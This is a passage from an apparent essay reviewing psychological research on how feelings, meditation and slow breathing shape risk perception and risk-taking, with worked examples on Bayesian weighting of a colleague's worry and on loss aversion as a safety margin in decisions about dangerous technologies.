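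Knowledge doesn't have a consistent effect either. In the same study, people who knew more about the subject on which the AI was giving advice thought the AI was riskier. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) found no relation between people's knowledge of AI and how risky they thought it was for AI to make medical decisions. It suggests that regular users of chatbots may come to see less risk because they have learned what to expect. Such experience could reasonably make them less worried about everyday mistakes, which they see and can learn from, but it would be a poor reason to feel safe from a catastrophe, which they haven't seen.

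All of this concerns ordinary harms like bad medical advice. People might judge an AI catastrophe quite differently, since many have only films and other people's descriptions to go on.

### Enthusiasm as well as dread

Enthusiasm can lead people to underestimate a technology's danger, just as dread can lead them to overestimate it. In the replication, people judged technologies about 0.6 points safer on a ten-point scale after reading only about their benefits. Most of the debate about calm and fear, however, is about unpleasant feelings.

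Tobacco companies have exploited this for decades. Slovic describes a half-page cigarette advertisement that used the word "natural" thirteen times, and argues that advertisements that make people like smoking probably also make it seem less dangerous. He says young people mostly start smoking because it is new and exciting, and give little thought to the risk. More than 85% of adult smokers say they wouldn't start if they could choose again. Promoters of nuclear power have similarly called reactor accidents "excursions", and opponents of genetically modified food have called it "frankenfood".

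Dread also distorts judgments of benefit. The largest change in the replication was a one-point fall in judged benefits after people read about high risks. Someone terrified of AI may therefore underrate what it could do for medicine, and calming down could help them judge its benefits more accurately.

Reducing dread can make the bias worse if excitement stays the same. Suppose an executive's excitement about a new system counts as +5 and her dread as −4, for an overall feeling of +1. If meditation removes three-quarters of her dread but none of her excitement, her overall feeling rises to +4. If she relies on the affect heuristic, she will then judge the system safer and more useful than before, even though she has learned nothing new about it. If meditation had instead removed three-quarters of both feelings, the total would be +0.25, and she would have little feeling either way to mislead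 her.

Some evidence suggests that feelings about bad events and feelings about good events affect choices separately. Slovic describes a study that used the card game Damasio gave his brain-damaged patients, in which some decks carry large losses. People who said they reacted strongly to bad events drew less often from those decks, and people who said they reacted strongly to good events drew more often from decks with large gains. Someone who became less sensitive only to losses might therefore take more risks.

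Equanimity should in principle avoid this problem because it applies to pleasant feelings too, but Juneau's French sample suggests that people can easily have one half of it without the other. A technologist who meditates to cope with anxiety has an obvious reason to work on staying steady under stress, but much less reason to temper their excitement, which is enjoyable and helps to raise money.

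Someone who managed both would still need an estimate of the danger. Asking narrower questions is one way to improve that estimate. Sokolowska and Sleboda found that feelings about a hazard guided people's general judgments of its risks and benefits but not their specific ones. A director who asks her staff how risky a new pathogen laboratory is will probably learn how they feel about it. She would do better to ask how often a glove tears, how many people work on the floor below, and how long it would take to notice that one of them was infected.

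## When is worry evidence of danger?

Suppose a member of the director's staff can't say how often a glove tears, but has felt uneasy about the laboratory for weeks. The director has to decide whether this unease is evidence about the laboratory or only about the staff member.

### Feelings as information

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore think people routinely treat their feelings as evidence. When people judge something, they ask themselves, usually without noticing, "How do I feel about this?" The affect heuristic is one example. Relying on feelings this way often works, but someone who feels bad for an unrelated reason can mistake that feeling for a reaction to what they are judging.

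Schwarz became interested in how mood affects judgment because his own life looked better on some days than on others, although nothing important had changed. In the first of two experiments that he and Clore reported in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), 61 students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, and then rated their satisfaction with life in general. The researchers told some students that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing. Describing a sad event made students less satisfied with their lives, but it had little effect on those who had been told that the room made people tense and depressed.

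In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people, either on the first sunny days of spring or after several days of rain. People were more satisfied with their lives on the sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

These experiments were small, with roughly ten to fourteen people in each group. Replication Index's *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack’s (1999) “Reports of Subjective Well-Being”* calls the evidence for some related claims about life satisfaction weak and biased.

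If the results are right, though, they could matter for practised calm. Pointing out a possible cause of people's moods changed their judgments only when the moods were bad. Schwarz and Clore say in *Mood as Information* (2003) that they had expected this, because sad moods seem to need more explanation than happy ones. So a director who feels pleasantly calm after meditating may be less likely than an anxious one to ask why she feels that way, and pointing out the cause might not help much.

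The researchers had also made up the story about the room. The students' sadness came from the event they had described, and they discounted it because the researchers had offered another plausible cause. A manager could lead a worried engineer to discount her worry in the same way by telling her she is just overworked, whether or not that is why she is worried.

Schwarz and Clore think moods mislead people more easily than emotions do. An angry person is angry about something in particular, whereas people often don't know what put them in a bad mood. Schwarz and Clore also suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into general irritation. Equanimity could help here. If an engineer's alarm about a valve passes without leaving her in a vague bad mood, it shouldn't affect how she reads the next report.

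### Recognising unrelated anxiety

Some people are better than others at working out what caused a feeling. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker* (2013), Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté tested whether this skill protects people from unrelated anxiety. They measured the skill with multiple-choice questions about which event probably caused a particular emotion. Côté told the Rotman School of Management that asking people to rate themselves doesn't work because their answers are very biased.

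In the first experiment, some of the 108 students had one minute to prepare a speech, which they believed the researchers would film and show to other students. The rest prepared a grocery list. All of them then chose between a certain $1 and a one-in-ten chance of $10, which are worth the same on average. In the second experiment, 132 people prepared a speech or a grocery list and then decided whether to ask for information about a flu-shot clinic. The researchers counted not asking as the riskier choice. They also told some of these people that preparing a speech tends to make people anxious.

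Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, gives these figures for the people who prepared a speech:

| Share who made the riskier choice | Worse at understanding emotions | Better at understanding emotions |
|---|---|---|
| $1 or a gamble | 16.7% | 48.3% |
| Flu clinic, no explanation of their anxiety | 7.3% | 65.9% |
| Flu clinic, with an explanation | 46% | 49.8% |

Among people who prepared a grocery list, the skill made little difference. A brief explanation almost closed the gap, which is encouraging because explanations are easy to give.

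But people who are less swayed by anxiety don't necessarily choose better. Yip himself points out that turning down the flu information wasn't necessarily wise, so irrelevant anxiety may have pushed some people towards the better choice. The skill may not help with every kind of risk, either. *The roles of ability emotional intelligence in predicting affective decision-making* (Sambol, Suleyman and Ball, 2025) linked understanding emotions to better performance on one kind of emotional decision, but found no significant link between emotional intelligence and performance on a balloon-pumping game that measures risk-taking.

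Côté recommends that people facing an important decision ask themselves what they feel, why they feel it, and whether it has anything to do with the decision. He thinks anxiety caused by the decision is useful and may be a sign that more caution is needed. The advice is sensible, but it only filters out unrelated feelings. A phobia of flying would pass the test when someone is deciding whether to fly, even though the fear exaggerates the danger.

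The people who most need this advice may find it hardest to use. *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (Gasper and Clore, 1998) reports an experiment in which attributing anxiety to an irrelevant source lowered the risk estimates of people who were seldom anxious, but not of those who were often anxious. Gasper and Clore concluded that people more readily trust feelings that fit their usual temperament. If this also applies to calm, habitually calm people will be slow to question their calm. However, the attribution lowered both groups' estimates when people assumed that they should judge by facts and not by feelings.

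### Sweating before a bad card

An engineer's worry might be informative even if she can't explain it. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is a well-known explanation of how this could happen. When a choice turns out badly, the person has a bodily reaction and comes to associate it with that option. Part of the reaction returns when they consider the option again, sometimes without their noticing, and works as an "alarm bell".

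The main test of this idea is the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that Damasio's patients played. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes the rules. Players start with a $2,000 loan in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. Each card in the two bad decks pays $100, but some also carry heavy penalties, so every ten cards win $1,000 and lose $1,250. Each card in the two good decks pays only $50, but every ten cards win $500 and lose $250.

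The same team had reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) that healthy players began to choose better, and to sweat slightly when about to choose from a bad deck, before they could say which decks were bad. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, never developed this sweating. They kept choosing badly even after some of them had worked out which decks to avoid.

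Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original researchers had asked only broad questions about what was going on in the game. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the same questions and got much the same results. They asked another 20 to rate each deck and estimate what it paid. At every check, starting after 20 cards, most of these students could identify one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Those who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choice.

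They also suggested that the sweating may have been a reaction to uncertainty, since winnings from the bad decks varied more. In a version of the game where the good decks varied more, players sweated more before choosing from those decks, although they clearly preferred them.

The patients may also have done poorly because they struggled to give up a deck that had started well. One of the bad decks pays out on nine cards in a row before the first loss, which is $1,250. When other researchers rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients did about as well as healthy players.

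Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis doesn't require players to be ignorant of which decks are bad. They think an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps people act on what they know, which would explain why some patients chose decks they knew were bad. They also accept that emotions can do harm, and that patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people in certain tasks. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the hypothesis might still be true, but that simpler explanations could account for all the evidence.

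Later studies have given the somatic marker hypothesis only modest support. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and doing well in the card game. Across eight studies, the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was even smaller (0.10), and they thought selective publication had probably inflated the results. Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, ran two studies of 36 people each with a simpler game and found that sweating before a choice didn't reliably predict good choices in either.

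A bodily alarm may also accompany a risky choice without preventing it. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, reanalysed data from 49 players. When players sweated noticeably more than usual, their odds of choosing a bad deck next were about 14% higher. This seemed to happen mainly in the first 30 cards, but the evidence for a change over the game was weak.

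Even if the hypothesis is right, it is a poor reason to trust gut feelings about an unprecedented catastrophe. Healthy players can develop a sense of alarm because they lose money repeatedly in one sitting. An engineer at a plant that has never melted down is more like a player on the ninth card of that bad deck, who has only seen it pay.

Wright and Rakow describe a related problem. People tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn the odds from experience, and too much when they read a description of the odds. So an engineer who has spent thirty years at a plant without an accident may be too relaxed, while a newcomer who has just read the safety analysis may be too worried.

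### How much one person's worry should count

Suppose a director thinks there is a 5% chance that a new project is dangerous, then learns that a colleague is worried about it. The colleague worries about 80% of dangerous projects and 40% of safe ones. Among 1,000 similar projects, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe, and the colleague would worry about 40 of the dangerous ones and 380 of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the colleague's worry should raise the director's estimate to 40/420, or 9.5%. If the colleague weren't worried, the estimate should fall to 10/580, or 1.7%.

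The table compares him with a chronic worrier and a very calm person. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for catastrophic risks.

| Colleague | Worries if dangerous | Worries if safe | Chance of danger if worried | Chance of danger if not worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | 80% | 40% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Chronic worrier | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Very calm person | 20% | 5% | 17% | 4.2% |

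In this example, the chronic worrier's worry is almost useless as evidence of danger, because he worries about nearly everything. The director should take the very calm person's worry much more seriously. But that person stays calm about 80% of dangerous projects, so their silence should hardly reassure her, and should reassure her less than the chronic worrier's silence would.

These differences can affect what the director should do. In the earlier smoke-detector example, the expensive precaution was worth taking if the chance of danger was above 10%, and the cheap investigation was worth doing if it was above about 0.11%. The very calm person's worry would justify the precaution even without an investigation, while the first colleague's worry would not quite be enough. Nobody's silence would lower the chance of danger enough to justify skipping the investigation.

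However, becoming calmer doesn't automatically make someone's worry better evidence. Suppose the first colleague takes up meditation and then worries about only 20% of safe projects, but still about 80% of dangerous ones. His worry now raises the chance of danger to 17%, and his silence lowers it to 1.3%, so he is a better guide in both respects. But if meditation halves all his worrying, to 40% of dangerous projects and 20% of safe ones, his worry raises the chance only to 9.5%, as before, and his silence now lowers it only to 3.8%, which makes him a worse guide than he was before he meditated.

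If two people like the first colleague become worried independently, the chance of danger rises to 17%. If the second is worried only because the first is, the chance stays at 9.5%. People catch anxiety from each other. Shu, Hassell and colleagues (2017) showed people film clips of others facing threats, and viewers with more emotional empathy reported feeling more anxious.

Few people worry as indiscriminately as the chronic worrier in the table. *Self-reported interoception, worries and protective behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Vig, Ferentzi and Köteles, 2023) found a correlation of only 0.25 between worry about the virus and general anxiety among 265 Hungarian adults. So most of the variation in worry came from something other than an anxious temperament. Some of it may have come from beliefs about the facts, especially since one of the three questions measuring worry asked people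 how likely they thought they were to catch the virus.

A director could estimate how well her colleagues' worry tracks danger by recording what worried them and what later went wrong. This would work for leaks and failed tests, which happen often enough to count, but not for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

### Worry about a danger nobody has experienced

Worry may reflect tacit expertise, meaning knowledge that a person can use but can't fully put into words. An unprecedented catastrophe may begin with ordinary failures. An engineer who has dealt with hundreds of small faults might recognise a hurried test or a badly kept log as a bad sign before she can say what bothers her. Her unease could be good evidence that a valve will fail, but weaker evidence that the failure will cause a meltdown, because she has never seen one.

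People seem to consider expertise when they judge other people's fear. Elsey and Kindt (2021), in *Knowing when to trust your gut*, used short stories about characters facing heights and found that people's trust in a character's fear varied with the character's expertise. That makes sense for heights, where an experienced climber has had plenty of feedback. It is less clear who has comparable experience with a new technology, since a scientist may know exactly how a system works but have no experience of it going badly wrong.

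Worry may instead only reflect what the worrier already believes. Suppose a researcher reads an argument that a technology is dangerous, puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and starts to worry. If she then treats her worry as new evidence, she might raise her estimate to 9.5%, feel more worried, and raise it again to 17%, even though she has learned nothing since she read the argument. Elsey and Kindt note earlier research suggesting that people with specific fears do infer danger from their own anxiety.

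To tell these possibilities apart, a colleague could ask her what she has noticed, but people with tacit expertise may struggle to answer. It may be easier for her to compare cases. If she is equally worried about every system the laboratory builds, her worry about the latest one isn't evidence that it is more dangerous than the others, although her general argument may still be right. If the first five systems didn't trouble her and the sixth does, somebody should find out what is different about it. Likewise, a director who has felt equally relaxed before every launch can't take her calm before the next one as a sign that it is safe.

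## Does practised calm make people take more risks?

A director with a good estimate of how dangerous a launch would be still has to decide whether to go ahead, and her calm could affect that decision without changing the estimate. In 2026 two research teams reported that a few minutes of meditation or slow breathing makes people take more risks, although other experiments suggest the opposite.

Psychologists had mostly expected mindfulness to make people more careful. *Calm and smart?*, a review of research on meditation and decisions, describes a study of 309 students in which the more mindful ones had less severe gambling outcomes. In another study, meditation seemed to help 18 people who had given up drugs make better decisions about risk. But people with gambling or drug problems often take too many risks, so what helps them may not help someone who is already cautious.

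### Five minutes of meditation

JCU Singapore's *Study* (2026), a James Cook University press release, describes two experiments by the psychologist Lucy Tan and her colleagues Golubickis and Macrae. In each experiment, 300 people spent five minutes either following a guided meditation on their breathing, doing an exercise that encouraged them to immerse themselves in their thoughts and emotions, or doing a puzzle.

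The first group, who took part online in the UK, then played the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Each pump of a virtual balloon adds money but makes the balloon more likely to burst, and players lose the money from any balloon that bursts. The second group, in Singapore, played the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task, in which players choose how many boxes to collect. Each box is worth money, but one contains a bomb, and players who collect it lose everything they earned in the task. In both experiments, the people who had meditated took more risks than the others.

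Someone might pump a balloon more because they learn differently from earlier bursts, think a burst is less likely, or mind losing the money less. Tan's team fitted a computational model to the choices to separate these reasons, and concluded that meditation had changed only the last, by reducing loss aversion.

For example, a person who gives losses twice the weight of gains will turn down a coin toss that wins $15 or loses $10, because losing $10 weighs as much as winning $20. If they come to give losses only 1.2 times the weight of gains, losing $10 weighs as much as winning $12, and they will accept. The press release's example of loss aversion, someone who prefers a certain $50 to a gamble for $100, actually shows risk aversion, since neither option involves a loss.

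The distinction is a problem for Tan's explanation. Alem, Behrendt and colleagues also used the bomb task in *Mind training, stress and behaviour* (2021), and they say loss aversion doesn't affect it, presumably because nobody can finish with less money than they started with. Tan could still be right if players come to think of the money they have collected as theirs, so that the bomb seems to take it away. The explanation would then depend on how players see the game as well as how they choose.

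*Brief mindfulness based meditation enhances the speed of learning* (Golubickis et al., 2024) reported an experiment in which a short meditation made people learn faster from better-than-expected results. The 2026 experiments found no change in how people learned from feedback, so it is still unclear whether brief meditation mainly affects how people respond to bad outcomes or to good ones.

The press release doesn't give the size of the increase in risk-taking among the meditators, so it's hard to know how much the result matters. The effect appeared in two countries and two games, though, and using three activities strengthened the design. If Tan had compared meditation only with the puzzle, the difference might have arisen because the puzzle made people more cautious.

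Tan worries that someone who meditates regularly before making investments could have a different threshold for risk "without ever realising it". Her concern is reasonable, but it is a guess, since her participants meditated once, for five minutes, and she doesn't yet know how long the effect lasts. She also thinks the effect could be useful, because an overly cautious surgeon or pilot can be dangerous, and someone less afraid of losing may act more decisively.

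### Slow breathing

Military and police trainers teach people to breathe out slowly to stay calm under pressure. Wenhao Huang, Soyoung Park and their colleagues in Germany tested how this affects people's choices, according to idw's *Slow Breathing Can Influence Brain Activity and Decision Behavior*. Their 41 participants breathed at their natural pace in one part of the experiment, and breathed in for two seconds and out for eight in the other.

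Meanwhile, participants accepted or refused a series of gambles (Dolan, 2026, *Neuroscientists uncover a surprising link between your breathing rhythm and your willingness*). Each gamble had a 50% chance of winning between €10 and €30 and a 50% chance of losing between €5 and €15. Participants had three seconds to decide, and at the end the researchers picked three of their decisions and settled them with real money.

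People accepted more gambles when they breathed out slowly. Possible gains influenced their choices more than before, while the influence of possible losses stayed about the same. People didn't take longer to decide, and their choices weren't more random.

Slow breathing also made the time between heartbeats vary more, a sign that the part of the nervous system that helps the body rest was more active. It had no effect on sweating or pupil size, which reflect arousal, so participants were calmer by only one of these three measures.

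ScienceAlert's *Deep Breathing to Calm Your Nerves May Actually Increase Risk-Taking Behavior* reports that the participants were few, healthy and about 25 years old on average, and that the researchers call the result a proof of principle. Comparing each person with themselves makes a small sample more informative. But participants almost certainly noticed which way they were breathing, so their expectations may have influenced their choices.

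Huang's team and Tan's team therefore explain extra risk-taking differently. Suppose someone with a loss weight of 2 is offered a coin toss that wins €18 or loses €10. The gain feels like 18 and the loss like 20, so they refuse. If their loss weight falls to 1.5, as Tan's explanation suggests it might after meditation, the loss feels like 15 and they accept. If their loss weight stays at 2 but gains count for a third more, as in Huang's explanation, the gain feels like 24 and they also accept. In this simple model only the ratio between the two weights matters, so both changes would lead to the same choice on every coin toss.

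Equanimity should affect gains and losses alike, so neither change is quite what it should produce. If it halved the weight of both, this coin toss would feel like a gain of 9 against a loss of 10, and the person would still refuse. On this reasoning, complete equanimity wouldn't make people take more risks. Tan's meditators seem to have minded losses less without wanting gains any less, and Huang's participants wanted gains more. Both groups resemble the executive who loses her dread of a new system but keeps her excitement.

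### Whether fear makes people cautious

Calm might make people take more risks by removing fear that was holding them back, though it is less clear than one might expect that fear has this effect.

In the first study in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, fearful people took fewer risks only if they seldom looked at their situation as an outsider would. Among people who often did this, the more fearful ones took more risks. In a third study, making people afraid or angry had no overall effect on the risks they preferred.

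In *I Feel Therefore I Decide*, people tolerated more risk when they felt afraid, sad, angry or disgusted. *Chasing emotional losses* also links feeling bad to more risk-seeking, both across people and in the same person over time. Perhaps people who feel bad gamble because a win would cheer them up. However, that paper's review of earlier work found no consensus on how pleasant or unpleasant feelings affect attitudes to risk.

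Differences in what people could lose may explain part of the disagreement. *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking* mentions an experiment in which the threat of an electric shock made people avoid gambles where they could lose money, but not gambles where they could only win. If that is right, fear should affect decisions about a dangerous technology more than decisions about a game with only prizes.

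The main finding in that paper was that people took more risks when they felt relieved that a danger had passed. There was no clear evidence that they took fewer while afraid. Practised calm might therefore increase risk-taking in some situations, because people with equanimity recover from alarm quickly. If an engineer's alarm about a valve gives way to relief within a minute, she might be most willing to take risks just as the meeting turns to whether to restart the plant. But her equanimity might also temper the relief, since equanimity applies to pleasant feelings too. Nobody seems to have tested this on meditators.

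Worry may affect choices differently from fear. In *The impact of pandemic-related worry on cognitive functioning and risk-taking* (2021), da Silva Castanheira, Sharp and Otto studied 1,517 people in the United States between April and June 2020. Those who worried more about the pandemic paid closer attention to the stated probabilities when choosing between gambles. Sunstein's argument about probability neglect would suggest the opposite, although he was writing about more intense emotions. The worriers also processed information more slowly.

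The researchers only compared people who worried more with people who worried less, so the study does not show that worry helps people weigh odds or that calming them down would make them worse at it. Someone who takes probabilities seriously might have worried more in the spring of 2020 for that very reason.

### Changing how a gamble feels

Researchers have also asked people to change their feelings deliberately, and found that reappraisal makes people less loss averse when they apply it to the gamble itself. *Heightened aversion to risk and loss in depressed patients* describes experiments by Sokol-Hessner and colleagues in which people who reappraised their choices became less loss averse and had weaker physical reactions. One way to reappraise a choice is to think like a professional trader, for whom any single loss is a small part of a long series.

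Suppression seems to work differently. In a card game described in the same paper, people who used reappraisal took more risks, while people who used suppression took fewer. Among the depressed patients, those who suppressed their feelings more were also more loss averse. So an official who hides her fear might stay just as cautious or become more so, while one who has talked herself out of it might become less cautious.

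The trader's way of thinking makes sense when losses are small and frequent, but neither it nor Altman's trust that things work out applies to an unrecoverable catastrophe.

Results conflict when people reappraise an emotion unrelated to the decision they are about to make. In one experiment, people who reappraised the fear and disgust they felt from film clips then pumped the balloons more. They also did better in the early part of the Iowa Gambling Task, before players work out which decks are bad. They weren't simply reckless, because a reckless player would have kept drawing from the decks with the largest prizes.

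Morawetz, Mohr and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity*, found the reverse. They showed people unpleasant pictures and asked them either to let themselves react or to observe with detachment, for example by telling themselves that it was only a picture. After each picture, participants chose between an investment with a fixed 5% return and a riskier one. They chose the safe investment more often after detaching themselves. The researchers found this in two samples, but both the samples (22 and 29 people) and the effects (0.24 and 0.16 of a standard deviation) were small.

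In the second sample, unpleasant pictures alone did not change people's choices compared with neutral ones. Morawetz and colleagues therefore suspect that the effort of controlling an emotion changed people's choices, because the self-control carried over into the next decision. If they are right, the extra caution may not extend to experienced meditators, for whom staying calm presumably takes less effort.

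They also suggest why the film-clip experiment had a different result. Players of the balloon game see when a balloon bursts, so people who had just practised reappraisal could have used it on their disappointment too. Morawetz's participants got no results until the end, so they had only the pictures to react to.

Detachment can also change what people believe. In the third study in *Fear From Afar*, people who distanced themselves from their emotion felt less fear and then gave more optimistic estimates of risk. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the effect is real, it is more worrying than lower loss aversion. A director who minds losses less can still know that a launch has a 1% chance of disaster, but a director whose estimate has drifted down to 0.1% would underestimate the danger.

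### Weeks of practice

A five-minute exercise is a poor substitute for practised calm. Courses lasting several weeks come closer, and the results of the two best examples here lean slightly towards caution.

Alem and colleagues randomly assigned 139 Edinburgh students to a four-week online mindfulness course or to a series of history documentaries that took a similar amount of time. They played the bomb game before the course, just afterwards and five months later. The course had almost no effect on the number of boxes students collected just afterwards. After five months, the mindfulness group had cut back by about 4.5 boxes compared with the documentary group, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

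A second way of scoring the same choices did show a statistically significant increase in caution at five months. But this score gives extreme players a lot of weight. Someone who collects 50 boxes scores 0, someone who collects 75 scores −2, and someone who collects 90 scores −8. A few bold students becoming more cautious could produce much of the result. The mindfulness group had also started out less cautious on this score, so the course may only have closed a gap that was there by chance. By five months, 42% of the mindfulness group and 29% of the others had stopped attending.

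The students who took the course felt less stressed, although their levels of the stress hormone cortisol didn't clearly change. But just after the course, they were more likely to describe themselves as "happy-go-lucky" and less likely to call themselves careful thinkers. Five months later, the share who were overconfident about how they would do on a test was 14.5 percentage points higher than in the documentary group. With so many measures, one or two such differences could easily be due to chance, but overconfidence would be a serious side effect in someone who runs a reactor.

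Duan, Nordin and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of short-term mindfulness intervention on risk decision-making*, found a larger move towards caution among 44 final-year Chinese students. They chose students who had taken a lot of risks in an initial test, then gave half a four-week mindfulness course and the other half nothing. The share of risky choices fell from 47% to 33% in the mindfulness group and hardly changed in the other group.

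This is weak evidence that mindfulness itself changed how students behaved. The course included more than two hours a week with an instructor and a group, and either of these could have had that effect. The detailed figures also don't quite fit the overall ones. Students chose between a guaranteed 10 units and one of three gambles, and if they saw each gamble equally often, the detailed figures imply a fall only from about 45% to 38%.

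Nearly all the fall came from one gamble, a 50% chance of winning 50. The mindfulness group took it 72% of the time before the course and 55% afterwards. They barely changed how often they took a 20% chance of 20 or a 30% chance of 30, both of which are worth less on average than the certain 10.

Single sessions don't consistently make people bolder, either. Bulla-Holthaus, Kairies-Schwarz and Mussio (2025), in *The effects of cognitive load and mindfulness meditation on decisions*, had 246 German students choose between safer and riskier lotteries twice. In between, the students either meditated or just waited for five minutes. Some also had to keep a seven-digit number in mind during the second set of choices. Their choices changed as follows:

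| What students did | More risk-seeking | No change | More risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | 12.3% | 62.9% | 24.7% |
| Waited, then remembered a number | 14.6% | 59.4% | 25.8% |
| Meditated | 20.1% | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| Meditated, then remembered a number | 7.5% | 68.3% | 24.1% |

Bulla-Holthaus and colleagues conclude that meditation makes people's choices steadier when their minds are busy. But their statistical tests compare meditators who had to remember a number with meditators who didn't, and those who didn't were unusually changeable. They moved towards both risk and caution more often than the students who waited, which looks more like inconsistency than boldness. This could be chance, though, since the researchers estimate that they needed over 380 people per group to detect small changes and they had at most 65.

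The students could only win money in these lotteries, so loss aversion had little chance to affect their choices. This may be why the results differ from Tan's. Meditating also didn't clearly slow the students' hearts any more than waiting did, so five minutes in a quiet booth may calm people about as well as a guided meditation.

Bulla-Holthaus and colleagues also cite a survey of French adults in which more mindful people described themselves as more cautious but didn't choose more cautiously when real money was involved. Many meditators probably think of themselves as cautious, so a questionnaire may be a poor measure of how cautious they are.

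### When taking more risk pays

All this leaves open whether extra risk-taking is a bad thing. In most of these experiments, the bolder choice earned more money on average.

The balloon game is a good example. In the version that *The moderating role of legal emotions* describes, each balloon is equally likely to burst at any point from 1 to 128 pumps. If a player plans to stop after x pumps, the balloon survives if its bursting point is higher than x, which is true of 128 − x of the 128 possible points. The player's average earnings, counted in pumps, are therefore x(128 − x)/128:

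| Planned pumps | Chance the balloon survives | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77% | 23.0 |
| 40 | 69% | 27.5 |
| 64 | 50% | 32.0 |
| 88 | 31% | 27.5 |
| 98 | 23% | 23.0 |

Average earnings rise up to 64 pumps and then fall, and most people stop well before 64. Someone who usually stops at 30 and goes on to 40 after meditating will burst more balloons but earn about 20% more on average. If they wanted to earn as much as possible, they were too cautious before.

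Average winnings in the bomb game follow a similar formula, x(100 − x)/100, which peaks at 50 boxes. Alem's students collected about 46 on average before their course. Collecting either 46 or 54 boxes earns 24.8 on average, and the best possible average is 25, so a player who collects 46 has very little to gain from being bolder. In this game, moderate changes in risk-taking affect how much people's winnings vary but hardly affect the average.

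Huang's gambles were usually worth accepting because the possible gains were about twice as large as the possible losses. If the amounts were spread evenly over their ranges, only about one gamble in sixteen would lose money on average. Morawetz's riskier investments had expected returns of between 5% and 11%, so they were never worse on average than the safe 5%. After their course, Duan's students less often chose a gamble worth 25 on average over a certain 10. Duan and colleagues accept that the students' choices became more prudent but not more economically rational.

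Researchers offer generous gambles because loss-averse people would refuse nearly all the fair ones, leaving few differences to measure. But experiments with only generous gambles can't show whether calm people would also accept bad ones more often. A better test would include some gambles that lose money on average. If meditation made people accept more of those too, it would be increasing their appetite for risk without improving their judgment.

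The students risked a few euros of their own winnings, whereas a director's decision to launch also endangers the laboratory's neighbours, who may get little of the profit. And most of the gambles had a fairly large chance of going wrong, often one in two, so they provide little evidence about how calm affects choices when a disaster is very unlikely.

### Loss aversion as a safety margin

Consider a gamble that looks more like a dangerous technology, with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 60. The average gain is 0.99 and the average loss is 0.60. People with different loss weights would see it as follows:

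| Loss weight | How the gain feels | How the loss feels | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.20 | Refuse |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | Accept |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.60 | Accept |

Accepting is worth 0.39 on average (0.99 − 0.60). So if meditation reduces a director's loss weight from 2 to 1.5, it leads her to accept, which is the better decision if her figures are right.

If she has underestimated the harm and the loss would really be 120, the average loss is 1.20, and accepting the gamble loses 0.21 on average. Her calmer self would have accepted it, but with a loss weight of 2 she would have refused, because giving losses too much weight cancelled out her underestimate of the harm.

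Loss aversion here works like the safety factor engineers use when they build a bridge to carry twice the expected load. A director with a loss weight of 2 accepts this kind of gamble only if she thinks the loss is below 49.5, so even if the true loss is twice her estimate, it is still below 99, the point at which the gamble stops being worthwhile. In general, a loss weight of 2 protects her if she underestimates the harm by a factor of up to 2, and a weight of 1.5 protects her up to a factor of 1.5.

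Whether she needs the protection depends on how wrong her estimate could be. If there is some chance that the loss is 120 instead of 60, refusing is better only when that chance is above 65%. But a 1% chance that the loss is 6,000 is enough to make accepting wrong, because the average loss is then 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 6,000, or about 119, which is nearly the same as a certain loss of 120.

Estimates of tail risks often have this second kind of uncertainty. An engineer may have a good idea of the damage an ordinary accident would do but very little idea of how bad the worst one could be. Feelings are unlikely to correct a wrong estimate, since people barely feel the difference between one large number of deaths and another. In decisions about these risks, becoming less loss-averse could be dangerous even if it makes a person a better investor.

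Loss aversion is still a crude safety margin. It gives the same extra weight to a loss of exactly €10 on a coin toss, where nobody has underestimated the risk, as to a catastrophe that nobody understands. It also depends on what people see as a loss, so it can fail when they most need it.

Suppose the company has spent years on its system and the director already counts the gain of 1 as hers. Cancelling the launch now feels like a certain loss of 1. Launching carries a 1% chance of losing 61 (the 60, plus the gain she was counting on), an average loss of 0.61. Both options are now losses, so a loss weight of 2 doubles both, to 2 and 1.22, and she launches. This is the same gamble she refused before, but her loss aversion no longer stops her from taking it. Calm might help here if it let her stop thinking of the profit as already hers.

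She can also build the safety margin into her estimate of the harm. If she doubles that estimate from 60 to 120, launching has an expected loss of 1.20 against an expected gain of 0.99, so she should refuse even if she gives losses no extra weight. If she already counts the profit as hers, launching has an expected loss of 1.21 against a loss of 1 from cancelling, so she should still refuse. The margin should be larger the less anyone knows about the worst case, and for some technologies doubling the estimate would be far too little.

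## Do calm people notice more or less?

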